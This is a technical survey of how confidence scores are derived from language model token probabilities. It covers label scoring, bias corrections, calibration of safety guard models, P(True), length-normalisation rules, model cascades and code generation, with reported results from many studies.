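Scoring labels by their probability was a sensible way to test older models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that base models such as GPT-3 followed instructions too poorly for anyone to interpret the text they wrote. Models tuned for conversation write usable answers, but they often start with a preamble, and the most probable label at the first token can differ from the answer that follows.

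*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the first-token choices of six tuned models with their written answers on MMLU. The two differed on 9% to 51% of questions, depending on the model. Llama 2 7B had the highest rate, so on about half the questions, a confidence read from its first token belonged to a different answer from the one a user would see. Its written answers were right 41.0% of the time and its first-token choices 34.9%. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the first-token choice and the written answer differed on only 13% of questions.

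Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, describe two ways that reading a model's answer from its first-token probabilities can fail. The model may put most of its probability on a token that isn't a label, in which case the total label probability is low. It may also use a label as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is the valid label A but the answer is C. The total label probability is high in that case, so the error can be detected only from the written text.

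Their correction is prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply for it. They used "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", after which the natural next token is a letter. Prefilling raised the average accuracy of eight tuned models across 14 tests by between 1.8 and 25.9 percentage points, and they also report better calibration for every model. A direct instruction in the prompt was less reliable. It raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on MMLU from 33.9% to 70.2%, close to the 72.1% from prefilling, but lowered Ministral 8B's from 62.1% to 57.0%, while prefilling raised it to 63.9%. Prefilling can also lower accuracy, as it did for Gemma 7B, which fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on a test of moral decisions. It also requires an interface that lets the user write part of the model's turn. Without one, users can compare first-token choices with written answers on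 a sample of questions to check whether the score can be trusted.

The first token's probability isn't necessarily a good confidence score for free text. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that forcing tuned models to start mathematics answers with an improbable token barely changed how often the answers were correct.

### Labels with several tokens or several spellings

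Many natural labels are longer than one token. If their first tokens all differ, the first token is enough to identify the label. But labels such as "lung-left" and "lung-right" may share a first token, in which case the software has to score each label in full. It multiplies the probabilities of the label's tokens, following the chain rule, and renormalises the products over the list of labels.

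Labels that span several tokens have some of the same problems as sequence probabilities. A number such as 12 may consist of the tokens "1" and "2". Unless the product includes the end marker, "1" always scores at least as high as "12", because the score for "12" is the score for "1" multiplied by another probability. In *OmniMed-Jev*, a study of medical image models, Tang and Chen (2026) scored every count from 0 to 32 as a possible answer to how many cells a picture showed. The top-scoring count was wrong for all 126 pictures, although the same model's written answers were exactly right for 13% of them. Tang and Chen attribute the failure to their reconstruction of the probabilities, not to the model. Their formula has no end marker, which may partly explain it. Giving each option a letter avoids the problem, but the model may be biased towards some letters.

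A label's probability can also be split across several tokens that mean the same thing, since "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front are usually separate tokens. Suppose a model gives "Yes" 0.35, "yes" 0.15 and "No" 0.40. Software that looks only for the capitalised forms reports "No" with a confidence of 0.53. Adding the probabilities of "Yes" and "yes" first makes the answer "Yes", with a confidence of 0.56. Nakkiran and colleagues used the same sum over meanings. Variations in capitals and spaces are easy to list, but a list for a label such as "positive" would also need "good", "favourable" and many other words. It is therefore safer to name the exact label in the prompt and check how much probability falls outside it.

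### Bias towards a letter or a position

A model may favour a letter or a position in the list regardless of which option is there, and the label's probability then includes that preference. The prompt can create this preference. When Wang and colleagues added a sample question whose answer was C, Llama 2 70B chose C as its first token about 85% of the time on a set of opinion questions, compared with 32% when they only told it to start with a letter. Changing the sample answer to "A/B/C" moved its choices towards A and B.

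The most direct way to correct for option order is to ask the question several times with the options in different orders and average the probability for each option's content. If Jupiter gets 0.80 when it is option A and 0.50 when it is option C, its average is 0.65. Each order takes another run of the model. Wang and colleagues asked every opinion question in ten orders and found that first-token choices varied more than written answers in five of the six models, so averaging is most needed for first-token scores.

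Developers who train their own classifier can shuffle the options during training instead. Tang and Chen did this for image classification, and 90% of their model's answers stayed the same when they shuffled the options at test time. Shuffling doesn't remove every effect of a label's name. Tang and Chen cite an experiment by Sun and Xu in which swapping the definitions attached to the option names changed a substantial fraction of a model's answers.

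Contextual calibration needs only one extra run of the model, on an input with no content, such as a space. It treats the resulting label probabilities as the model's bias. It then divides each label's probability on a real input by that label's probability on the blank input, and renormalises the results. The best test of the method so far is on models that screen for unsafe text.

### Safety classifiers

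A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a user's message or another model's response is safe. Many guards write "safe" or "unsafe", and the renormalised probability of that token is their confidence. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. Average ECE ranged from 0.14 to 0.29 on users' messages and from 0.11 to 0.28 on responses. The guards were mostly overconfident, and several made most of their predictions with confidence above 0.90. Calibration also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on messages, but its ECE on individual datasets ranged from 0.04 to 0.34, so a confidence threshold that suits one kind of message may fail on another.

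Llama Guard 2 gave "safe" a probability of 0.989 when the message was a single space. Contextual calibration treats this high probability as bias, so it divides each label's probability on a real message by its probability on the blank one, then renormalises. If a real message gets 0.95 for "safe" and 0.05 for "unsafe", dividing by 0.989 and 0.011 and renormalising raises "unsafe" to 0.83, which reverses the verdict. With two labels, the correction only moves the threshold for "unsafe", in this case from 0.5 to 0.011, and never changes how messages rank by their probability of being unsafe. The assumption of bias is also doubtful for a guard model, because a blank message really is safe and the high probability of "safe" is partly a correct judgment.

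Contextual calibration lowered average ECE on users' messages for five of six guards, by at most 0.03, but raised WildGuard's from 0.14 to 0.24. It also raised ECE on responses for seven of nine guards. Temperature scaling lowered ECE on responses for eight of the nine, by no more than about 0.03. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one dataset and applied it to all the others. This is realistic for a guard used on unfamiliar text, but it probably limited the improvement.

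Newer guards are not reliably better calibrated. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models in *Safety Reconstructed*, including their own LLaDA-Guard. The table shows five of them. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a guard ranks unsafe text above safe text, where a perfect score is 1.

| Guard | AUPRC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 |
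| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.088 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.095 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.127 |

Qwen3Guard ranks text best but has the worst calibration of the five classifiers. LLaDA-Guard has the best calibration, slightly ahead of Llama Guard 3. It normally hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can predict them, once with the label "safe" in view and once with "unsafe", rather than reading a verdict token. A sigmoid function converts the difference between the two log-likelihoods into the probability that the text is unsafe. Every hidden word contributes to the score, so a single alarming phrase has less influence. When Lek and colleagues made the same trained network predict the verdict token instead, its average AUPRC on five datasets fell from 0.916 to 0.889. That comparison favours predicting hidden words, because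 they had trained the network to do so.

A guard's confidence can also reflect the safety of the request instead of the response it is judging. Lek and colleagues paired the same safe responses first with safe requests and then with unsafe ones. The share that Qwen3Guard classified as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points. The rise was 6 points for LLaDA-Guard and almost zero for two guards that use separate prompts for judging requests and responses.

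Poor calibration matters most when a guard passes uncertain cases to a person. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard that decides a case automatically only when its confidence is above a threshold. A version trained without its calibration loss scored well on the cases it decided, but only because it decided far fewer cases, which would leave reviewers with much more work. A fair comparison therefore has to report how many cases each guard decides as well as how often it is right.

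### A classification head or a generated label

A classification head is a small trained layer that turns a language model's internal activations directly into one score per label. It avoids the problems with spelling, preambles and probability outside the labels, because it scores only the labels. Using one requires training it and having access to the model's activations.

Tang and Chen compared the two approaches using the same base model, MedGemma 1.5 4B, and 23,558 training cases. They trained one version to write its answer as text. The other, OmniMed-Jev, takes a prompt that lists candidate answers, each followed by a marker. Its head uses the activations at each marker to score the candidate before it, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The candidates can change from one question to the next because they are part of the input.

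The version that writes text did not directly provide a probability for comparison. Tang and Chen first asked it to include its confidence with the answer, but none of the 726 replies contained a usable value. They then calculated probabilities from its logits by scoring every candidate answer in full and renormalising. For X-rays with several possible findings, they asked a separate yes-or-no question about each finding. The table compares these probabilities with those of the head.

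| Task | ECE, written answer | ECE, head | Top label right, written answer | Top label right, head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the tissue or organ | 0.26 | 0.08 | 55% | 64% |
| Findings on chest X-rays | 0.30 | 0.01 | 52% | 94% |
| Counting cells | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0% | 32% |
| Measurements from images | 0.13 | 0.09 | 47% | 48% |

The head is better calibrated on every task, but the largest gaps reflect how the text model's probabilities were rebuilt more than they reflect its written answers. On X-rays, the text model had learned to write a list of findings, so the yes-or-no questions used to rebuild its probabilities were unfamiliar. Its rebuilt answers were right only 52% of the time, although its written lists were about as accurate as the head's. The counting comparison has the fault already described, and the head's figures there include 75 easier decisions. Even on tissues and organs,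 the text model's written answers were right for 127 of 200 images, compared with 128 for the head, while the top label of the rebuilt probabilities was right for only 110. For at least 17 images, therefore, the confidence was for a label that the model didn't write.

The remaining evidence favours the head for calibration but not for ranking. Tang and Chen measured how strongly accuracy varied with confidence on tissues and organs and on measurements, and the rebuilt probabilities did slightly better than the head on both. Fitting a temperature to the rebuilt probabilities might have narrowed the calibration gap. The head also had denser training, with 155,729 separate decisions drawn from the same images, and Tang and Chen acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this training from that of the head itself.

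Na (2026) reports a similar contrast between guards in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* ResponseGuard, which has a classification head, had an ECE of 0.043, and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.015. Deferring the half of cases it was least confident about cut its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%. The other guard writes about 238 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, and 99.8% of its verdict scores were at zero or one. At their normal thresholds, the two guards detected harmful responses about equally well. When Na allowed false alarms on only 1% of safe text, the reasoning guard caught only about a tenth as much harmful text as before, because so many tied scores leave almost no room to adjust the threshold. The guards have different base models and training objectives, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the classification head from the effect of omitting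 the reasoning.

### P(True)

P(True), introduced by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, turns judging any generated answer into a two-label classification. The system puts the question and the model's answer in a new prompt and asks whether the answer is true or false. It then reads the probabilities of the two label tokens and renormalises them to sum to 1. If "True" has a probability of 0.72 and "False" 0.18, P(True) is 0.80.

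P(True) estimates the probability that an answer is correct, whereas the answer's own token probabilities give the probability of generating that exact text. When a model is asked to name a president, its probability is split between correct answers such as Obama and Lincoln. If the model instead evaluates each answer separately, P(True) can be close to 1 for both. The number of tokens in the answer and the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris" also matter much less. P(True) therefore avoids several of the objections to treating a sequence probability as a classifier's confidence, and it requires only one more prompt and at most one new token.

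P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct, has the same weaknesses as other label-token probabilities. The model may favour "True" over "False" whatever the answer, and may give some of the probability to other words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True) was higher when the answer appeared in the model's own turn. A model that has learned a false fact can also repeat the error when it checks its answer, and faulty reasoning in the prompt may cause it to misjudge the answer.

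### Confidence beyond the token probabilities

Asking a model about its answer is only worthwhile if the reply adds information that the token probabilities lack. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for such information inside models. They studied stated confidence, which the model gives in words or numbers, rather than P(True). Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions.

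Experiments tested whether the model computes its confidence only when asked or has already done so by the time it finishes the answer. The key position was the line break straight after the answer. Adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" pattern to the activations there raised or lowered the model's later stated confidence, while the same change one token later had no effect. Copying the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one also lowered the stated confidence, even though the question and answer stayed the same. With a short prompt, preventing the model from attending to the line break changed the stated confidence in about 21% of cases, while preventing it from attending to the question and answer had no more effect than a control. The model therefore seems to store an assessment as it finishes the answer and retrieve it when asked.

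That assessment includes more than token probabilities. Six summary statistics of the answer's log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer, which produce the probabilities of its first token, didn't affect stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that the line break played the same role in Qwen 2.5 7B, and most of their tests on a reasoning model also supported this.

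These percentages describe the model's stated confidence, not whether its answers are right. The simple average of the answer's log-probabilities was better at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71 for stated confidence. Combining the two could still help, because they contain partly different information. Dang and colleagues did this for multiple-choice questions about images, using a small logistic model that also includes how closely the two agree and how far the top label leads the second. They report that the combination improved both calibration and error detection for open and commercial models.

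## Combining token scores into one number

The usual way to combine an answer's token probabilities into one confidence score is to use a fixed formula, such as a product, an average or a minimum. These formulas take almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the probabilities, but different formulas often rank different answers as least reliable. Much of this difference arises because the number of tokens affects each formula differently.

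### The rules

Let p₁ to p_n be the probabilities of the n tokens in a response. The sequence probability, p₁ × … × p_n, is a sensible confidence score when a single wrong token makes the whole response wrong. If each pᵢ is the chance that token i is right, given that everything before it is right, the product is the chance that the whole response is right. Token probabilities only approximate those chances, and Gupta and colleagues point out that the approximation errors compound as a response gets longer.

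Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, give a theoretical argument for the product. They start from proper scoring rules, which are penalties that a forecaster minimises, on average, by reporting the true probabilities. Each rule leads to a different measure of uncertainty. The logarithmic rule leads to the entropy of the distribution over all possible responses, which takes many samples to estimate. The zero-one rule charges a penalty of 1 whenever a response sampled from the model differs from the model's most probable response y*, so the expected penalty is

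1 − p(y* | x).

This score requires the sequence probability of only one response, y*, the most likely one. Greedy decoding approximates y*, and Aichberger and colleagues report that the resulting score matches or beats established methods, including some that need many samples. The derivation does not justify adjusting for length, and the paper calls length normalisation a heuristic. However, the zero-one rule applies the full penalty even when two responses differ only in wording.

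The length-normalised probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

(p₁ × … × p_n)^(1/n) = exp((log p₁ + … + log p_n) / n).

Perplexity is the inverse of the length-normalised probability and gives the same ranking in reverse. Length normalisation treats reliability as a rate per token and assumes that length alone is not evidence of whether a response is right. *MARS* (2024) notes that the normalised values no longer form a probability distribution. If a model has four equally likely responses of two tokens each, their sequence probabilities are 0.25 and add up to 1, while their length-normalised probabilities are 0.5 and add up to 2.

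The arithmetic mean, (p₁ + … + p_n) / n, also gives every token equal weight but reacts less to very low values. One token with a probability near zero pulls the geometric mean towards zero but lowers the arithmetic mean by at most 1/n. This can make the arithmetic mean better at detecting errors. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) averages the confidence of each pair of neighbouring words and scores a response by its lowest pair. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean within pairs cut AUROC by about 0.20 on RAGTruth, a collection of responses that models wrote from supplied documents. One very improbable word can give the whole response a score near zero under the geometric mean, while the arithmetic mean keeps half of the neighbouring word's confidence.

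The minimum token probability uses only the weakest token:

min(p₁, …, p_n).

Scoring an answer by its minimum token probability assumes that an error will show up at the model's least certain token and that the other tokens add nothing useful. Quantiles generalise the minimum: with the token probabilities sorted from lowest to highest, the α-quantile is the value a fraction α of the way up the list. The 0-quantile is the minimum, the 0.5-quantile is the median, and a larger α ignores more of the low-probability tokens.

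Token entropy uses the whole next-token distribution instead of only the probability of the chosen token. At position i it is

Hᵢ = − Σ pᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it is highest when every token is equally likely. A response's uncertainty score can be the mean of its token entropies or the maximum. The mean corresponds to the length-normalised probability and the maximum to the minimum token probability, with the sign reversed in both cases.

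Entropy distinguishes a choice between two candidate tokens from a choice among many, which the chosen token's probability cannot do. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.30. If one other token has the remaining 0.70, the entropy is 0.61 in natural-log units. If seven others have 0.10 each, it is 1.97. However, entropy is the same whichever token the system picks, so it doesn't show when sampling has drawn an unlikely one.

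### A worked example

Suppose a model writes three answers. Answer A has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. Answer B has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.99 and one with a probability of 0.30. Answer C has twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.95.

| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking, most to least confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.486 | 0.274 | 0.358 | A, C, B |
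| Length-normalised probability | 0.786 | 0.879 | 0.950 | C, B, A |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.800 | 0.921 | 0.950 | C, B, A |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.95 | C, A, B |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 | B, C, A |

A ranks first by the product because it is short, and last by either mean because one of its three tokens is weak. B ranks last by the product and the minimum but first by the median, which doesn't reflect its weak token. The minimum gives a more useful warning if that token is the year in a sentence about a battle, but the median is more useful if the model was only choosing between "large" and "big", and we can't tell which is the case from the scores alone.

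The entropy rankings depend on the probabilities of the tokens the model didn't write. Suppose every token in the example except B's weak one has a single alternative. If B's weak token also has one alternative, with a probability of 0.70, mean entropy ranks the answers B, C, A. If it has seven alternatives at 0.10 each, mean entropy ranks them C, B, A. The ranking by maximum entropy also changes, from C, B, A to C, A, B.

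### Why the scores depend on length

The sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If the geometric mean of the token probabilities stays at 0.95, the product is 0.60 for 10 tokens, 0.08 for 50 and 0.00004 for 200. A threshold that accepts most short answers will then reject nearly every long one.

The minimum token probability also tends to fall as responses get longer, because a longer response has more chances to include a low-probability token. If each token independently has a 2% chance of falling below 0.3, the chance that a response of n tokens has no such token is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for 10 tokens and 13% for 100. A threshold of 0.3 on the minimum would then flag 18% of the 10-token responses and 87% of the 100-token ones, even if both were right equally often.

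Averages tend to rise with response length because later tokens are often easier to predict, since earlier ones have already settled what the sentence is about and how a word or phrase must end. Gupta and colleagues found that average token probability rose with position in translations from French to English. Suppose the first token of every response has a probability of 0.5 and all later ones have 0.98. The length-normalised probability is then 0.70 for 2 tokens, 0.86 for 5 and 0.95 for 20, although each response contains the same single uncertain choice.

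Response length also affects how much the average log-probability varies. If token log-probabilities vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens, so it is five times as large for 4-token responses as for 100-token ones. Short responses will then make up most of the lowest and most of the highest averages, even if the average doesn't tend to rise or fall with length.

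Quantiles show a mix of these effects. The 0.1-quantile of a 10-token response is close to its lowest token scores, whereas in a 100-token response about ten tokens score below it. A long response could therefore contain several wrong tokens that barely affect the quantile. High quantiles tend to rise with length as easy-to-predict later tokens accumulate.

### What length normalisation leaves behind

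Dividing by length removes the penalty on long responses but makes the score depend on how the tokeniser splits text into tokens. The tokeniser in *Under the Influence* (2026) splits "only" into "on" and "ly" but keeps "even" whole. Suppose each word has a probability of 0.25, and "ly" is certain after "on". The product is 0.25 for both words, but the geometric mean is 0.25 for "even" and 0.50 for "only", because the certain second token counts as much as the uncertain first one.

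The same problem can change which label a classifier picks. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B sort Yahoo questions into topics by comparing the probabilities of the full topic names. The model chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often when the token probabilities were multiplied together. Switching to the geometric mean made it choose "Business & Finance" too often, because "Finance" is almost certain once the model has written "Business &".

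Dividing each label's length-normalised probability by the same quantity for inputs with no content, such as an empty string, corrected the remaining bias. This extends contextual calibration to labels with several tokens. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over eight datasets. Macro-F1 measures classification quality out of 100 and weights all labels equally.

| Way of scoring the labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
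|---|---|---|
| Product | 54.2 | 49.7 |
| Geometric mean | 54.7 | 48.7 |
| Product, divided by its value on blank inputs | 15.4 | 14.6 |
| Geometric mean, divided by its value on blank inputs | 63.5 | 60.3 |

Length normalisation alone barely changed the result. Contextual calibration alone made it far worse, because short labels have high probabilities on blank inputs and dividing by those probabilities penalised them too heavily. Using both was much better overall, although it did worse than the plain product on two datasets with only four or five simple labels. These results concern choosing a label rather than judging whether an answer is right, but they show how much of a score can reflect the label's form instead of the input. The correction also needs a fixed list of labels, which free text lacks.

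A partial adjustment divides the log-probability by n^α, where α = 0 gives the plain sum and α = 1 gives the average. *LBR* (2026) examines this rule in recommendation systems, where a language model writes the title of a product or film and software restricts it to existing titles. Many positions then have only a few permitted tokens, whose probabilities are close to 1. Dividing by length counts these tokens in full, which can inflate the scores of long titles. Values of α close to 0 often gave the best recommendations, even though substantial length bias remained.

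### Tests on model cascades

Gupta and colleagues studied how output length affects confidence scores in model cascades. They used FLAN-T5, a family of instruction-tuned Google models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters. In their main experiments, FLAN-T5 Base answered every input, and a rule deferred the lowest-scoring inputs to the larger FLAN-T5 Large. They tested deferral rules on 17 datasets covering classification, question answering, reading comprehension and translation.

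Their measure is based on a deferral curve, which plots the quality of the cascade's answers against the share of inputs it defers. Raising the score threshold increases that share from none to all. The area under the curve is the average quality across all shares. Deferring inputs at random gives a straight line from the small model's quality to the large model's, so the area under it is the average of the two.

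On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, random deferral had an area of about 0.084. The sum of log-probabilities, which ranks responses exactly as the sequence probability does, scored 0.073, worse than random deferral. Their average scored 0.087, and a learned rule that combines several quantiles scored 0.097. The table shows the percentage change from random deferral on this and other datasets.

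| Dataset | Sum | Average | Minimum | 0.8-quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +2.4 | +15.5 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +7.3 | +10.4 |
| German–French translation | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| French–English translation | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 | +2.2 | +3.0 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | +2.2 | +1.7 | +2.2 | −0.7 | +2.0 |
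| TyDiQA, Finnish | +3.1 | 0.0 | +1.9 | −3.1 | +2.8 |
| TyDiQA, Indonesian | +7.4 | +3.9 | +6.5 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
| TyDiQA, Swahili | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | −9.7 | +5.2 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.8 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |

All the fixed rules tie on BoolQ and IMDb because the reference answers in both datasets are one token long. With one token, the sum, the average, the minimum and every quantile are the same number. The learned rule can still differ slightly, because it doesn't have to defer the least confident answers first.

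The sum beat both the average and the learned rule on all three TyDiQA sets, which are in different languages. Answer lengths in these sets varied widely, with a mean of 10 to 14 tokens and a standard deviation of 21 to 27, so length bias alone can't explain the failure on TriviaQA. The sum probably did better on TyDiQA because the small model's long answers there were often wrong, so penalizing length helped. The test sets had only 499 to 782 questions, and the learned rule had fewer than 4,000 training examples per language, compared with 10,000 for TriviaQA.

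The French–English translations show that length can help identify which outputs to defer to the large model. The sum deferred mostly long outputs, and the average deferred mostly short ones. An ideal rule, based on how much the large model would improve each translation, also deferred longer outputs more often, but this tendency was weaker than with the sum. The longest outputs tended to be poor because the small model had started repeating itself, in one case writing "a little bit" over and over.

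Different quantiles caught different faults in the same translations. The minimum flagged repetitions and characters that the model couldn't represent, because both produced improbable tokens. The 0.8-quantile mainly deferred short outputs, because they had few of the easy later tokens. No fixed quantile was best on every dataset, so Gupta and colleagues trained a small neural network to combine the quantiles.

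The network receives 22 numbers for each response: the sum, the average and 20 quantiles. For tasks with right and wrong answers, it learns to predict whether the large model is right where the small one is wrong. For translation, it predicts how much better the large model's output is according to BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. In many cases, the network did worse when given the raw list of token probabilities, padded with zeros to the same length. A quantile has the same meaning in every response, but a given position in the raw list can hold an important word in one response and a comma in another.

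Adding activations from the two models usually helped further. These were the small model's final activations, averaged over the response, and the large model's first-layer activations for the first token. They raised the area from 0.097 to 0.100 on TriviaQA and from 0.711 to 0.722 on MNLI, but required running part of the large model on every input.

These results measure when deferral helps, which is different from whether the small model's answer is wrong. Gupta and colleagues also measured how well each score predicted that the large model would do better than the small one. On TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.31 for the sum, 0.53 for the average and 0.68 for the learned rule. The sum's AUROC of 0.31 means that the large model tended to help most on questions where the small model's sequence probability was high. Judging by the random baseline, the two models were right only about 8% of the time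 on average. Many of the small model's least confident answers were probably to questions that the large model couldn't answer either, so deferring them gained nothing. A score could therefore detect errors well and still perform badly on this measure. The learned rule also had an advantage because, unlike the fixed rules, it had labelled examples showing when the large model helps.

### Subtracting the effect of length

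A simpler correction estimates the effect of length on a score and subtracts it. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, first measured that effect in three base models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, using up to 2,000 examples from each dataset. In all 24 combinations of model and translation dataset, uncertainty rose with length when computed from the sequence probability and fell when computed from the length-normalised probability or from mean token entropy, though the downward trend was usually much weaker.

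On one-sentence summaries of news articles, length normalisation, which is used to avoid length bias, made the bias stronger and reversed its direction. With the length scale normalised, the slope for Llama 3.1 8B was +0.14 for the sequence probability and −0.26 for the length-normalised probability. For Gemma 2 9B, the slopes were +0.05 and −0.30.

The correction fits a straight line to the uncertainty scores u of a set of responses, as a function of the number of tokens n:

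predicted u = αn + β.

It then replaces each score with its residual, the actual value minus the predicted value. Suppose the line predicts an uncertainty of 3.0 for a 20-token translation and 7.5 for a 50-token one. A 20-token translation that scores 4.0 has a residual of +1.0, and a 50-token translation that scores 7.0 has a residual of −0.5. The longer translation looks less reliable by raw score but more reliable by residual, because it is more certain than usual for its length. Fitting the line doesn't require knowing which responses are right.

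Residuals discard all of the linear effect of length, including any part that predicts quality. Where length matters for quality, Vashurin and colleagues fit another line to graded examples:

predicted quality = δn + γ.

The corrected uncertainty is then

u − predicted u − predicted quality.

If long solutions to mathematics problems tend to be wrong, predicted quality falls with length, so subtracting it raises the uncertainty of long solutions. This works only if the two predictions are on comparable scales, because the formula weights them equally.

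They used the version without the quality line for translation, reasoning that translation quality hardly depends on length. Their own measurements only partly support this. Across the 24 combinations and three automatic quality metrics, 45 of the 72 trends between length and quality were statistically significant at the 5% level. The slopes were small, at most 0.18 in either direction, so the simplification probably loses little. Some of the trends may also come from metrics that favour certain lengths.

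The table shows the average gain in PRR, which measures how much rejecting low-scored answers improves the quality of the rest. COMET and MetricX are automatic metrics of translation quality, XSum is the set of news summaries, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Score before correction | Translation, COMET | Translation, MetricX | XSum | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | +0.09 | +0.18 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
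| Length-normalised probability | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | +0.08 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.08 |

Sequence probability gained most from the correction on translation, where its length bias was strong and had little to do with quality. For Llama 3.1 8B translating from Finnish to English, the correction raised PRR from 0.19 to 0.47 with COMET as the grader. Corrected mean token entropy usually had the highest PRR. With COMET, it ranked first or tied for first in 22 of the 24 combinations.

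On GSM8K, longer solutions were less often right. The sequence probability already gave them lower confidence, so correcting its bias changed almost nothing. The length-normalised probability wrongly gave them higher confidence, and correcting that bias raised PRR from 0.30 to 0.38 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.36 for Gemma.

The correction doesn't always help. It lowered PRR for the sequence probability from 0.43 to 0.41 on one set of Russian–English translations, and had almost no effect on a score that compares the wording of several sampled answers, which already depended less on length. More flexible curves didn't reliably help either. In a test with Llama, replacing the straight line with a quadratic lowered PRR for mean token entropy on all eight translation datasets, and a cubic did about as well as the line. Since the slopes varied with the model and the dataset, the line should be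 fitted to responses by the same model to the same kind of prompt.

This correction needs less data than the learned rule for cascades and is easier to inspect, but it only adjusts for length. A response with one wrong token among many that are easy to predict will still have a high confidence score after the correction, unless its average is low for its length.

### Generated code

Programs are a useful test of the different rules because one wrong token can make a whole program fail. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) scored programs by five OpenAI and Google models on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and the database query language SQL. They counted a Python or Java program as correct if it passed every test for its problem, and an SQL query if its output matched the reference query's. Grading therefore depends much less on wording than it does for ordinary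 text.

They also tested two scores based on the K most probable tokens at each position, which suits commercial interfaces that don't return the full distribution. They rescale those K probabilities to add up to one, calculate their entropy Hᵢ, and convert it to a confidence score called negentropy:

negentropy at position i = 1 − Hᵢ / log K.

Negentropy is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when the K tokens are equally likely. The lowest negentropy in a program is therefore the maximum token entropy, computed over the top K tokens and rescaled so that higher values mean more confidence. Another score, the probability margin, is the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens at each position, averaged over positions. The table gives AUROC for each score, averaged over the five models.

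| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Average probability margin | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Average negentropy | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Minimum negentropy | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Scores that use the weakest position did better than averages in every language. Minimum negentropy was the best of the five in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and language, and Bouchard and colleagues recommend it when there is no time or money to sample several programs. The minimum token probability beat the length-normalised probability in 11 of the 15. The largest gap between these two was for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, where the minimum token probability had an AUROC of 0.76 and the other had 0.58.

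The likely reason is that most tokens in a program are brackets, keywords and repeated variable names, which a model can predict easily whether or not the program works, so the few uncertain tokens have little effect on the average. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that SQL's rigid syntax gives even incorrect queries high token probabilities. Even the best token score left many errors undetected in Java and SQL, and the SQL results rest on only 270 problems. The comparison also omits the plain sequence probability and any correction for length, so it can't show whether a length-adjusted sum would have matched the minimum.

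The same experiments show that calibration can be a misleading guide to choosing a rule. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, the length-normalised probability had an ECE of 0.015, while the minimum token probability had an ECE of 0.824. The model solved 91% of these problems, and the length-normalised probability was close to that figure for most programs, right or wrong, so it was well calibrated almost by accident and did little to identify the failures. On SQL, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved only 24% of the problems, and the ECE of its length-normalised probability was 0.714, which suggests that the score still averaged about 0.95. The minimum ranked the Python programs better, but its values were far too low to read as probabilities of being right, because long programs usually contain at least one improbable token.

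The minimum has an advantage on only some kinds of answer. Bouchard and Chauhan compared it with the length-normalised probability on Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers to six sets of questions. They used F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted. The minimum scored higher on two multiple-choice sets and two factual sets, and the length-normalised probability scored higher on two sets of mathematics problems.

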